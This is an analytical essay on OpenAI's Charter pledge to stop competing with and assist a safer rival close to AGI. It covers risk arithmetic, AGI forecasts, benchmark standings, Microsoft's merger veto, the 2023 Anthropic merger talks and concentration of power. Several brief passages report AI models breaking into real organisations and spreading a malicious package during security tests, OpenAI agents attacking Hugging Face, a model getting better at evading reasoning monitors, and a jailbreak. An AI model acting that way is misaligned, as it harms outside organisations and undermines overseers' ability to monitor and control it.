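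### A worked example

The effect of the pledge depends on which laboratories keep competing and what they do with the extra time. The numbers in the table are invented. Laboratory B is in OpenAI's position, A is a rival with a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years, and C is a careless third laboratory. Each cell gives a laboratory's chance of building AGI first within two years and, in brackets, the risk of a major accident if it does.

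| Case | A | B | C | Total accident risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two careful laboratories race | 60% (20%) | 30% (20%) | none | 18% |
| B stops and assists A | 75% (8%) | 0% | none | 6% |
| A is careless, and the two race | 60% (30%) | 30% (10%) | none | 21% |
| B stops and assists a careless A | 75% (30%) | 0% | none | 22.5% |
| All three race | 55% (20%) | 20% (20%) | 15% (50%) | 22.5% |
| B stops but gives no help | 60% (20%) | 0% | 25% (50%) | 24.5% |
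| B stops and assists A, which pulls clear of C | 75% (10%) | 0% | 10% (50%) | 12.5% |

The total risk is the sum, across laboratories, of each one's chance of reaching AGI first multiplied by its accident risk. When two careful laboratories race, that is 60% × 20% plus 30% × 20%, or 18%. When B helps A instead, the total falls to 6%. Three points of that 12-point drop come from delay, because AGI is less likely to arrive within the two years, and some of that risk would return later. The other nine come from the greater care A takes when nobody is competing with it.

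If the leading laboratory is careless even without a race, a rival's help makes matters slightly worse, because the more dangerous laboratory becomes more likely to win. This is why OpenAI needs the two conditions that a qualifying project be value-aligned and safety-conscious.

Adding a third laboratory changes how much each half of the pledge helps. If B only stops, some of its customers, staff and chips go to C. A still has a competitor close behind, so it keeps cutting corners, and the total risk rises from 22.5% to 24.5%. If B also uses its resources to help A, A can get far enough ahead to slow down, and the total risk falls to 12.5%. With different numbers, stopping alone could still help. But when a careless developer remains in the race, most of the benefit is likely to come from the assistance, which OpenAI left to later negotiation.

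### Objections to the design

Nobody can measure a rival's chance of building AGI within two years, because the forecast depends on a contested definition and on secret work, and experts may disagree widely about both. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* argues that worrying that OpenAI might move the goalposts is premature, because "no goalposts exist". OpenAI had a similar difficulty with a contract term under which Microsoft would have lost its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once someone achieved AGI. Willison (2026) traces the term's history in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. It appeared to end in April 2026.

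People often have to act on rough probabilities, but OpenAI could also choose a trigger for its pledge that is easier to observe. Alaga and Schuett's "coordinated pausing" proposal, for example, uses tests for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it, other developers pause work on similar models, and they all resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds. This replaces a forecast with a test result and includes a way to restart, though the tests can detect only the dangers their designers thought of. Such an agreement might also break competition law.

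The pledge's trigger is vague, which matters more because OpenAI itself would decide when it had been met. Deciding that it had would mean giving up its own business, and its staff and investors would lose money. OpenAI could always find the rival not quite close enough to AGI or not quite safe enough. In its defence, OpenAI understands the technology better than most outsiders and has promised to minimise conflicts of interest. Its expertise is a good reason to consult it, but not to let it decide alone. Alaga and Schuett suggest that developers could share an outside auditor, whose findings about one laboratory would oblige the others to pause. A similar auditor could judge when the pledge applied, if rivals let it examine their unreleased work.

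Some damage will already have happened by the time OpenAI stops. Years of competition may have drawn in money, sped up rivals and used up time that safety researchers needed. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, systems that are already ahead of safety research keep creating risk during a pause, so stopping late does not undo the effects of racing earlier. But OpenAI could offer little help if it had stayed far behind the leaders, and the last stretch of the race may be the most dangerous. A credible promise could also calm competitors years before it took effect. These are good reasons to have the pledge, but they do not justify hurrying before it takes effect. In Altman's 2023 post, OpenAI goes further than the Charter and says that coordination among AGI projects to slow down "at critical junctures" will probably be important.

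Because OpenAI made the promise alone, a rival might take advantage of it. If a rival knows that OpenAI will stop competing once the rival's odds of success pass 50%, it has a reason to hurry towards that point or exaggerate its progress. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes a common view of the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. If that view is right, OpenAI would lose by stopping. Two of the conditions for cooperation that Askell and colleagues identify are also missing, because OpenAI could lose a lot if the rival did not reciprocate, and the rival would gain a lot from OpenAI's restraint.

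The paper on racing rejects the prisoner's dilemma view, partly because racing makes an opponent more likely to race too. A model by Fudenberg and Koh gives this some support. In it, firms that care only about profit still hold back when the danger is high enough, because a disaster would end their profits too. They race when the danger is low, and either outcome is possible in between. This gives OpenAI little protection if a rival's leaders do not believe in the danger. The wording about case-by-case agreements protects it better. OpenAI could offer its computers and staff only in exchange for audits or slower development, and withhold them from a rival that had cut corners to get ahead.

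Every laboratory may also consider itself the only trustworthy one. OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind. People who start or join a laboratory because they distrust the others are unlikely to consider those others "value-aligned". If each developer had a pledge like OpenAI's and judged its rivals this way, they could all keep competing without breaking their pledges.

OpenAI could reduce this problem by judging conduct instead of values. For example, it could ask whether a rival lets outsiders test its unreleased models or has ever delayed a product over safety. It should also compare the rival with the race that would otherwise continue, rather than with an ideal developer. In the two-laboratory example, with the same chances of winning as before, if A has a 20% accident risk while racing and B has 10%, the race carries a total risk of 15%. If B's help would again raise A's chance of success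 to 75%, helping A lowers the total as long as A's accident risk without a race is below 20%, which is twice B's risk while racing.

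## Whether the pledge's condition has been met

In March 2026 a post on the blog mlumiste argued that OpenAI's Charter required it to stop competing in the race to AGI and offer to help its rivals. The author considered Anthropic and Google value-aligned and safety-conscious, and believed both were ahead of OpenAI with AGI close. As evidence, the author noted that Altman was predicting AGI sooner than before and that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 ranked below both companies' models on a public leaderboard. The author conceded that the leaderboard, which is based on people's votes for the chatbot answers they prefer, is a weak measure of progress toward AGI.

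*Not for Private Gain* quotes Altman as saying that AGI "will probably get developed during this president's term". That term ends in January 2029, almost three years after the March post, so even this forecast extends past the two years in the Charter's example. He also predicted only that someone would build AGI, not that a rival would. A chief executive who is raising money has an interest in saying that AGI is near, so his forecasts are weak evidence of when it will arrive. They still matter because OpenAI would decide whether the pledge's condition had been met, and it could not reasonably tell investors that AGI was close while treating it as distant in that decision.

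The claim that OpenAI had fallen behind is weaker. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5.4 scores 156.5 and the stronger GPT-5.4 Pro 158.6, compared with 155.0 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 154.6 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The margins of error overlap, so the scores don't prove that OpenAI was ahead in March, but they don't suggest it was behind either. The top score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, so GPT-5.4 Pro's lead over Opus 4.6 equals roughly three months of progress.

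The author's conclusion would not follow even if all the premises were true, because the Charter's example requires a better-than-even chance that one particular project succeeds. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 70% chance that someone builds AGI within two years, made up of 30% for Anthropic, 20% for Google and 20% for OpenAI. AGI is near and Anthropic is ahead, but no rival is close to 50%. If OpenAI and a rival are evenly matched, the rival can't have a better-than-even chance of finishing first. The condition is easier to meet if "success" includes building AGI second, since several laboratories could then pass 50% at once. OpenAI's wording allows this reading, although "before we do" fits better with a rival that finishes first.

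### How near AGI is

The chance that any one laboratory builds AGI by a given date can't exceed the chance that anyone does. Someone who thinks probably no one will have AGI by late November 2028 can't also give Anthropic a better-than-even chance of building it by then. Published forecasts fall on both sides of that date, partly because they use different definitions of AGI.

OpenAI's September 2026 post *Research acceleration* sets a target of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but gives no probability of meeting it. The target covers only AI research, a small part of what the Charter's AGI would have to do, though an automated researcher might shorten the time needed for the rest. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, Brockman said that AGI was here, according to the newsletter Latent Space. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said only that the model was the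 automated research intern he had wanted. If Brockman is right, no rival can reach AGI before OpenAI, so the pledge can no longer apply.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, follows the trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) estimates that this length doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate it would grow 40 to 64 times in two years, and AI that can now complete a 16-hour task would then complete one that takes a person four to six months of full-time work. However, the trend comes mostly from software tasks with clear answers, and it could continue for years without producing a system able to run a hospital ward or a building site.

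On 26 July 2026, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. The weaker version has to pass a handful of tests, including exam questions and a video game, and the stronger one also needs physical skills, such as putting together a model car. If the August 2028 forecast has not changed since July, it now falls within the two-year window. But the Charter's definition includes physical work, so the stronger version, forecast for 2032, matches it better.

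A survey by the Forecasting Research Institute produced much later dates. Assuming AGI arrives this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median "superforecaster", someone with a strong forecasting record, in 2047 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, June 2026). The institute asked about AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. This standard is stricter than the Charter's, which requires AI to outperform humans only at "most" valuable work, but more lenient in that it leaves out manual labour. The institute warns that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

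Tests of real work show that AGI as the Charter defines it has not arrived. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index, met Epoch's standard for an employee. In June, The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reported on a test that gives models weeks' worth of emails, meeting transcripts and data. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, fully solved only 3% of the tasks. The article adds that stronger models' errors are harder to see because these models meet the obvious requirements but miss details scattered across several sources.

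Such results are less useful for judging the next two years, because the models are improving quickly. The top score on Epoch's index rose by about 8 points between September and late November 2026, a gain that would have taken about seven months at the earlier pace. Models are also getting better at physical tasks. On a test with a simulated two-armed robot, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% and its predecessor 27.6%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. OpenAI has also classified GPT-6.2 Astra as "High" for AI self-improvement, the first model with that rating it has released to outside users, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Ethan Mollick, a business professor quoted in thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, describes Fable 5.2 as "jagged AGI", meaning that it is brilliant at some tasks and poor at others. AI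 could therefore do a majority of valuable work by late 2028, but that would take faster progress than most of these forecasters expect.

### Which laboratory is ahead

OpenAI's standing on Arena, the leaderboard behind the March argument, now looks even worse. In the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, Google held the top three places and OpenAI had no model in the top ten, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology site. The summary warns that the votes reflect users' preferences, not ability. The scores support that warning. Fable 5.2 has 1,503 points, the same as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was released nine months earlier and scores about 19 points lower on Epoch's index. The differences at the top are also small. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 1,527 points, so people would prefer its answer to Fable 5.2's only about 53% of the time.

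OpenAI led Epoch's index in September, with GPT-6 Astra scoring 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scoring 164, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. On software tests alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. This matters because a laboratory could use a model that is good at software engineering to build its next model faster. By 26 November, the best public models from OpenAI and Anthropic were tied at about 174, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, a newsletter comparing the two companies.

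The main alternative comes from Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models. Its index gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Claude Opus 5.5 led the index in September. It still led on 27 October, after a revision of the index, with 58 points to 57 for GPT-6 Astra and 50 for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Souissi's *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus* (2026) reported that Gemini 4 Carbon took first place at the start of November with 60 points, one more than Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2 overtook it later that month with 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

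Fable 5.2 is clearly ahead when it is allowed the most computing per answer, but one setting lower it ties with its competitors at 62, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Price also matters, because a cheaper model may outperform people in more jobs than a slightly better one. In October, Opus 5.5 cost $10.04 per task on the index, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol came within four points of it for $1.27.

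Which model ranks first also depends on the tasks chosen. In October, Opus 5.5 came first on three of the nine tests in the Artificial Analysis index, and five other models shared the other six. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested only fields where they expect advanced AI to be most valuable, such as chip design, biology and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, although it did badly at software engineering.

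Public tests leave out laboratories' unreleased models. In November OpenAI published an internal measure of how well its models predict the next piece of text, in which a lower score is better. On Parekh's reading of OpenAI's chart, GPT-6.2 Astra scores about 0.76 and an unreleased model about 0.73. OpenAI can't use this measure to compare its models with Anthropic's, because each company calculates it on its own data. Rivals may also have unreleased models that are stronger than their released ones.

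OpenAI and Anthropic are therefore roughly level, with Google close behind or ahead depending on the measure. If "success" means finishing first, this is strong evidence that no rival has met the condition, because a laboratory that can lose first place within weeks is not the clear favourite that the condition requires.

### Whether Anthropic or Google DeepMind qualifies

Anthropic has the better claim to be safety-conscious. Amodei, its chief executive, pushed for the pledge to assist a rival when he worked at OpenAI. Anthropic let outsiders test Fable 5.2 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5.2, before releasing them, Hindustan Times reported. The testers included the AI Security Institute, a British government body, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks in the summer of 2026, according to its August post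 *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The pause is better evidence than a published policy because pausing is expensive.

Anthropic had good reason to be careful that summer. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems. Reuters reported a fourth hacking incident in September. These failures of basic containment count heavily against a company that wants help with something more dangerous, though disclosing them counts in its favour. A laboratory that reports no such incidents isn't necessarily safer, since it may not have looked for them.

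The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June, three days after its release, because of a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards). This is weaker evidence of carelessness. thezvi argues in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that experts can jailbreak any model if they try hard enough.

The change to Anthropic's pause commitment is harder to excuse. The company used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the policy in force since 24 February 2026, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported. The change came shortly before the March post and weakened the post's claim that Anthropic qualified. It also makes OpenAI's pledge more useful, because if OpenAI stopped competing, Anthropic might gain the lead its policy requires for a pause. OpenAI could ask for a firm promise to pause as part of any agreement,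 though Anthropic would have that lead only if Google were also far enough behind.

Whether Anthropic is "value-aligned" is less clear. It listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.2 trillion, according to Parekh, so it now faces pressure from public shareholders as well as rivals. But OpenAI can hardly treat commercial pressure as disqualifying, since it is preparing to sell shares itself.

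The case for Google DeepMind is weaker. 9to5Google reported that Google restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon when it announced the model in September, but Google might have done so because it was short of computing power rather than out of caution. The day before the announcement, Google signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but OpenAI and Anthropic signed it too, so it doesn't set Google apart. OpenAI's founders distrusted Hassabis in 2017, but that is poor evidence about the laboratory today. The larger difficulty is that Google DeepMind is part of a company with its own shareholders and products, so OpenAI would need to know who could order the laboratory to delay a model and whether they would do it.

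Given its own record, OpenAI has little reason to judge either rival strictly. Its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, and it paused some of its training afterwards. According to OpenAI's safety report, as cited by thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests at evading people who monitor its reasoning. But thezvi also cites GDPx results in which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 37.6% on alignment tasks and Fable 5.2 only 9.3%. Much of the gain came from tasks where Astra asked for permission before acting and did not leak personal data. These results don't show that either company is clearly safer.

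### How the verdict depends on the assumptions

The table applies the Charter's example to the evidence as of late November 2026. Under a lenient standard, published commitments are enough to count as "safety-conscious". A moderate standard requires conduct that involves some sacrifice, such as a pause or outside testing before release. A strict standard requires a firm promise to pause and no serious break-ins.

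| When AGI is likely | Measure of the lead | Standard | Has a rival met the condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| By August 2028 | Arena (Google leads) | Lenient | Arguably Google, if finishing second counts as success |
| By August 2028 | Epoch (OpenAI and Anthropic tie) | Moderate | Arguably Anthropic, if finishing second counts as success |
| By August 2028 | Artificial Analysis at the highest setting (Anthropic leads) | Moderate | Arguably Anthropic, but its lead is too small to make it the favourite to finish first |
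| By August 2028 | Any | Strict | Not Anthropic; doubtful for Google |
| 2032 or later | Any | Any | No |

The condition has probably not been met. The forecast for AGI matters most, because if AGI is expected in the 2030s, the condition is unmet regardless of which company is ahead or how careful it is. On the shorter forecast, Anthropic has a serious case for meeting the condition only if OpenAI counts a project that might reach AGI second.

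OpenAI's leaders can less easily rely on the later dates than most people can, because Altman expects AGI by January 2029 and Brockman believes it is already here. If they hold to a short forecast, then to deny that the condition has been met they have to argue that no rival is likely enough to succeed, or that none is safe enough to help. The first argument would fail if Anthropic or Google pulled clearly ahead, and the second is awkward for a company with a similar safety record.

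## The 2019 Microsoft contract and the 2023 merger approach to Anthropic

Even if a rival met the pledge's condition, OpenAI might not be free to merge with it. In 2019, about a year after publishing the Charter, OpenAI gave Microsoft the power to block its mergers, according to the New Yorker. OpenAI's directors discussed a merger with Anthropic anyway in November 2023, though for reasons that had little to do with AGI.

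### The merger veto of 2019

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026). Farrow and Marantz's New Yorker article, quoted by thezvi, reports that Amodei, then at OpenAI, had given Altman a ranked list of safety demands, with preserving "merge and assist" at the top. Altman agreed to that demand. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei discovered that someone had added a provision allowing Microsoft to block OpenAI from any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. Altman denied that the provision existed, so Amodei read it aloud to him and eventually made a colleague confirm it to Altman. Altman says in the article that he doesn't remember the exchange.

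The story seems to come largely from Amodei, who now runs a competitor and has reason to present his departure from OpenAI as a matter of principle. But it concerns the text of a contract, which is easier to check than a private conversation, and a colleague who was involved could confirm or deny it. In his reply, Altman says he has forgotten the argument but does not deny that Microsoft had a veto.

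His denial in 2019 could have been honest, since a chief executive may not know every clause of a long contract that lawyers are still changing. If so, OpenAI nearly closed its most important deal without its chief executive checking the contract against a promise he had just agreed to keep.

"Eighty per cent" exaggerates the damage to the Charter as written. The pledge is part of one of its four principles and does not mention a merger, so OpenAI could still have kept it under Microsoft's veto. The figure makes more sense as a measure of how much the pledge mattered to Amodei, who had treated it as the most important safeguard in the deal. The veto let an investor block a merger, which was the strongest form of the pledge.

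Investors in OpenAI's capped-profit company had agreed to put the Charter ahead of their own financial interests. If Microsoft accepted the same terms, OpenAI could argue that Microsoft must not use its veto merely to protect its returns when a merger would carry out the Charter. Microsoft could reply that a specific right to block mergers outweighs a general statement of priorities. The result would depend on the exact wording of both documents, and a dispute over it could easily last longer than the race the pledge is meant to end.

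### What a veto stops and what it leaves open

Investors often ask for a veto over mergers, because a merger can turn the company they paid for into something else. Such a veto is a problem for the pledge, because an investor bears much of the cost of a merger while everyone shares the benefit of a safer AGI. Suppose, with invented figures, that Microsoft's stake is worth $10 billion if OpenAI keeps competing and $6 billion after a merger. Microsoft would lose $4 billion by agreeing, so its directors would probably refuse unless someone covered the loss, even if they believed the merger would reduce the risk of a disaster.

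Microsoft would not always refuse a merger, though. If a rival were close to winning, Microsoft's stake in OpenAI might be worth only $3 billion without a merger. If the rival offered Microsoft $6 billion of its own shares, Microsoft would gain by agreeing. Such a deal would be much harder to reach with Google, which competes with Microsoft in cloud computing and office software and might not want it as a large shareholder. The veto therefore makes a merger depend on which rival is ahead and what it will pay, neither of which is related to whether the rival is safe.

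A veto can also do harm before anyone uses it. A rival that knows OpenAI can't promise a merger has less reason to spend weeks negotiating one or to reveal its secrets in the talks. The rival would have to bargain with OpenAI and Microsoft at once, while both laboratories might be racing.

The veto left most forms of assistance open because they don't require a merger. Individual researchers could also have resigned and joined the rival. However, moving most of the staff and the technology together might have looked like a merger, and Microsoft could have challenged it in court. Other parts of the contract could also restrict assistance. For example, an exclusive licence for Microsoft could prevent OpenAI from giving its models to another company.

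The table shows how Microsoft's rights might affect each form of assistance before and after Microsoft and OpenAI changed their agreement in April 2026. The entries are inferences from the reported terms.

| Form of assistance | Before April 2026 | Since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share safety research | Open, unless it reveals how licensed models work | Probably open |
| Test the rival's models | Open, if the rival agrees | Open, if the rival agrees |
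| License OpenAI's models to the rival | Microsoft's exclusive rights probably stood in the way | Exclusivity no longer prevents it |
| Lend computing power | Would probably need the cloud provider's consent | Would probably still need consent, but OpenAI has a wider choice of providers |
| Stop selling products | Possible, but would reduce payments to Microsoft | Possible, but would reduce payments to Microsoft until 2030 |
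| Merge | Microsoft could refuse, by the New Yorker's account | Unclear |

### Microsoft's rights in 2025 and 2026

Microsoft and OpenAI made a new agreement alongside the October 2025 restructuring. Ranasinghe (2026), in *Microsoft And OpenAI Has Amended Their Long Term Agreement*, describes it as giving Microsoft exclusive access to OpenAI's models and other intellectual property until OpenAI achieved AGI. In a joint statement on 27 February 2026, the companies said they had not changed the contract's definition of AGI or its process for deciding whether anyone had achieved it.

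They changed their agreement exactly two months later. Microsoft (2026) announced the new terms on 27 April, and OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* gives the same ones. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider, although they will normally appear first on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft stops sharing revenue with OpenAI. OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress".

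Willison reads those last words as the end of the AGI term, but adds "as far as I can tell". Directions on Microsoft (2026), written by analysts who follow the company, reaches the same conclusion without the qualification. Their reading is sensible because payments that continue regardless of what OpenAI builds can't also stop when it builds AGI. The licence also now has a fixed end date.

Even if the AGI term had survived, it would have done little to help OpenAI keep the pledge. The term released OpenAI from some of Microsoft's rights only once AGI had arrived, whereas the pledge could take effect about two years earlier. Microsoft would have kept all its rights during that time, when a merger would have been most useful.

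OpenAI may still have lost something useful with the term, which came with an agreed definition of AGI and an agreed process for deciding whether it had been met. The pledge has never had such a process. OpenAI could have adapted the one in the term to judge how close a rival was to AGI, though it is harder to settle a forecast than to decide whether a finished system meets a definition.

The end of exclusivity, by contrast, makes assistance easier, because OpenAI can now license a model to a rival without breaking an exclusive arrangement with Microsoft. OpenAI also has more freedom to buy computing elsewhere. Directions on Microsoft reports that OpenAI planned to buy two gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips and that Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the Amazon deal but took no legal action.

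Microsoft's remaining licence could discourage a rival from accepting help. If OpenAI's researchers worked on the rival's most advanced system and used what they learned in OpenAI's own models, Microsoft might gain rights to the result. A careful rival would want a written guarantee against this. Amazon could also complicate a merger, since each large new investor may ask for its own veto.

It is unclear whether Microsoft still has a veto over mergers. The announced changes concern cloud services, licences and payments, and the end of the AGI term doesn't imply that a separate right over mergers also ended. OpenAI also replaced the company in which Microsoft had originally invested, so the parties could have dropped the veto in 2025 or copied it into the new agreements. Even without a veto, Microsoft's 27% stake would give it influence. In an ordinary Delaware corporation, the owners of a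 majority of voting shares must approve a merger, so a 27% owner can't block one alone but doesn't need many allies, unless some shares carry more votes than others.

### The merger talks of November 2023

Four years after the dispute over the veto, OpenAI's directors asked Amodei for help. They dismissed Altman as chief executive on Friday 17 November 2023. Sutskever, a director and OpenAI's chief scientist, had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) reports that Helen Toner, another director, said that December that the board had acted because it no longer trusted Altman, not because of AI safety.

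The board needed a new chief executive at once. Reuters' *OpenAI's board approached Anthropic CEO about top job and merger* (2023) cites two people briefed on the matter, who said the board asked Amodei about replacing Altman and possibly merging the companies, and he declined both. The Decoder's *OpenAI board spoke with Anthropic about possible merger* describes the aim as recruiting Amodei as chief executive. The board then turned to other candidates and on Sunday offered the interim post to Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming service Twitch.

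Sutskever gave a different version under oath on 1 October 2025, in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he places the proposal on the Saturday, or possibly the Sunday. He did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had made the first contact, but he recalled a proposal that Anthropic merge with OpenAI "and take over its leadership". Toner told the other directors about it on a call. They then spoke to Anthropic's leaders, including Amodei and his sister Daniela. Sutskever said Anthropic was excited but raised practical challenges. He was "very unhappy" about the idea, but remembered the other directors as "a lot more supportive", and Toner as the most supportive.

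Toner called part of this account false after the transcript came out. In a post quoted by Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI’s Bombshell Deposition*, she denied making the call with Anthropic happen and disputed that the other directors had supported a merger. In later testimony, she said that Amodei as chief executive was "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options", according to AIChief's *OpenAI Board Eyed Anthropic Merger During "The Blip"*, which relays a report by The Verge.

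These statements conflict less than they first appear to. A director could want Amodei to run OpenAI without wanting the companies to merge, and Sutskever may have mistaken interest in Amodei for interest in the whole proposal. He was also recalling hurried calls from two years earlier, and said he was unsure how the contact began. Toner has a reason to distance herself from a plan that many people at OpenAI would have hated. Reuters' sources support the view that the board made the approach, but it remains unclear who first suggested a merger.

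When a lawyer asked Sutskever how long the talks had continued, he answered, "Extremely briefly." The Information, which broke the story in 2023, wrote that it was unclear whether the proposal had led to any serious discussion, as quoted in CoinDesk's *FTX-Backed Anthropic's CEO Declined OpenAI's Merger Offer* (2023). The phrase "near-merger" in later headlines, including Vocolife's *OpenAI Chaos*, is therefore too strong.

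### Why the merger failed

The Information's source said Amodei declined the post because of his position at Anthropic. Sutskever said Anthropic had raised practical obstacles, but he didn't know what they were. Marketing AI Institute suggests the two companies' agreements with their investors were the problem, which is plausible but only a guess.

Anthropic's ownership would have been a serious obstacle in any case. Google and Amazon, two of Microsoft's largest competitors, both had stakes in the company, which The Decoder noted would have made a merger awkward for Microsoft. If its 2019 veto was still in force, Microsoft could have blocked the merger. The talks seem to have ended before Microsoft had to decide, so we can't tell whether it would have done so.

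The board also faced opposition from OpenAI's own staff. According to Vocolife's summary of the trial testimony, the entire executive team was threatening to resign. Mira Murati, the head of technology, whom the directors had expected to steady the company, became unwilling to serve as interim chief executive. OpenAI's leaders believed the board might move the company's intellectual property to Anthropic, according to messages from that week described in Particle News' *Musk suit reveals 2017 plan to fold OpenAI into Tesla*. Whether or not the directors planned this, the fear of it must have made cooperation with them harder. Altman returned later that week, and Toner and Sutskever were among the directors who left the board.

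### Whether the board was using the pledge

On its face, the proposal resembled "merge and assist". OpenAI would have stopped competing with a rival known for its concern about safety, and the rival's leader, who had fought for the pledge in 2019, would have taken charge of OpenAI's staff and models.

The reasons for the merger talks differed from those in the Charter, however. In his account of the talks, Sutskever mentioned neither the Charter nor any belief that Anthropic was close to AGI. OpenAI was widely considered the leader in 2023, so Anthropic was not an obvious candidate to reach AGI first. The directors had lost their chief executive and feared losing the company. A merger would have rescued OpenAI from a crisis that its board had started, whereas under the pledge OpenAI would stop competing while it was still a working company.

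Toner came closest to the Charter's reasoning, in a meeting between the directors and the executives. Sutskever testified that the executives said OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied, in substance, that it would be consistent. Her logic matches the Charter's idea that OpenAI can fulfil its mission by helping others. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he thought she was definitely wrong at that point. He had good reason to disagree, because destroying OpenAI would not by itself have helped any other developer build AGI safely, and its staff could have gone on competing elsewhere.

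The November talks are better understood as an attempted rescue than as a use of the pledge, though a merger would have had some of the same effects as carrying it out. The pledge requires a rival that is close to AGI, and Toner said the dismissal was not about AI safety. One could still argue that the board was using the pledge, because the two-year forecast is only an example, and directors who thought the technology would be safer with Anthropic might not have needed a forecast.

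The 2023 merger talks are still useful evidence of how the pledge might work. They show that OpenAI's directors were willing to discuss merging with a direct competitor, which many people would have assumed no board would do. They also show that a board can't carry out a merger if its staff oppose it. A decision to stop competing would probably anger employees at least as much as Altman's dismissal did.

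Under the pledge, directors must also be able to conclude that a competitor is more careful than OpenAI, and they will be reluctant to do so if they could lose their seats for it. In October 2023, Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. Sutskever thought this "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, discussed her possible departure with Altman, and at one point supported it. There is, however, a fair case that directors should not criticise their own company in public.

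Personal ties could also undermine such a conclusion. OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy. That funder is linked to Karnofsky, a former OpenAI director who is married to Daniela Amodei. These ties do not show that Toner improperly favoured Anthropic, but they give opponents of a merger an easy way to attack it. Such ties are common because people who know enough to judge a rival laboratory have often worked with its founders.

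Sutskever testified that the board had rushed Altman's removal because it was inexperienced. OpenAI could reduce the risk of another rushed negotiation by settling some terms before a rival nears AGI. It could ask Microsoft and other large investors to waive any veto over a merger made under the pledge, and agree with likely rivals on what help each would accept. Investors might charge for the waiver, but probably less while nobody knows which laboratory will reach AGI first.

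## Whether assisting a rival would concentrate power or break competition law

Even if OpenAI's investors waived their rights, a merger could break its promise not to enable undue concentration of power. If OpenAI handed its staff, computers and research to the laboratory closest to AGI, one organisation would control what two had controlled before. Competition law also limits what rivals may agree with one another and which companies may merge.

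### Whether the promises conflict

The two promises conflict most clearly in a full merger. Davidson and colleagues listed exclusive access to the most dangerous capabilities as a risk factor for a coup, and a merged laboratory with a long lead would have such access. There would be no comparable laboratory to supply customers and governments that distrusted its leaders, or to hire employees who resigned in protest.

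According to the Free Press Journal, Altman wrote in September 2026 that the results could be "extremely dystopian" if one person or company used a very powerful AI to impose its worldview on everyone else. He did not want any single country or laboratory to accumulate outsized power. OpenAI argued in November that competition between developers prevents such concentration. If that is right, OpenAI would weaken this protection by leaving the race just before AGI.

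However, OpenAI never promised to merge. If it only tested a rival's models or shared safety research, both organisations would survive, and OpenAI's staff might learn enough about the rival's systems to raise an alarm. The fact that a merger is not literally a "use" of AI is a weak defence, because OpenAI would be supplying the means for whatever the merged company did next.

A better defence is that a rival almost certain to build AGI first will gain the power whether or not OpenAI helps, and OpenAI could offer its help in return for a share of the control. But a rival with barely better than even odds could easily fail, and by ceasing to compete, OpenAI might turn a contest between several laboratories into a monopoly.

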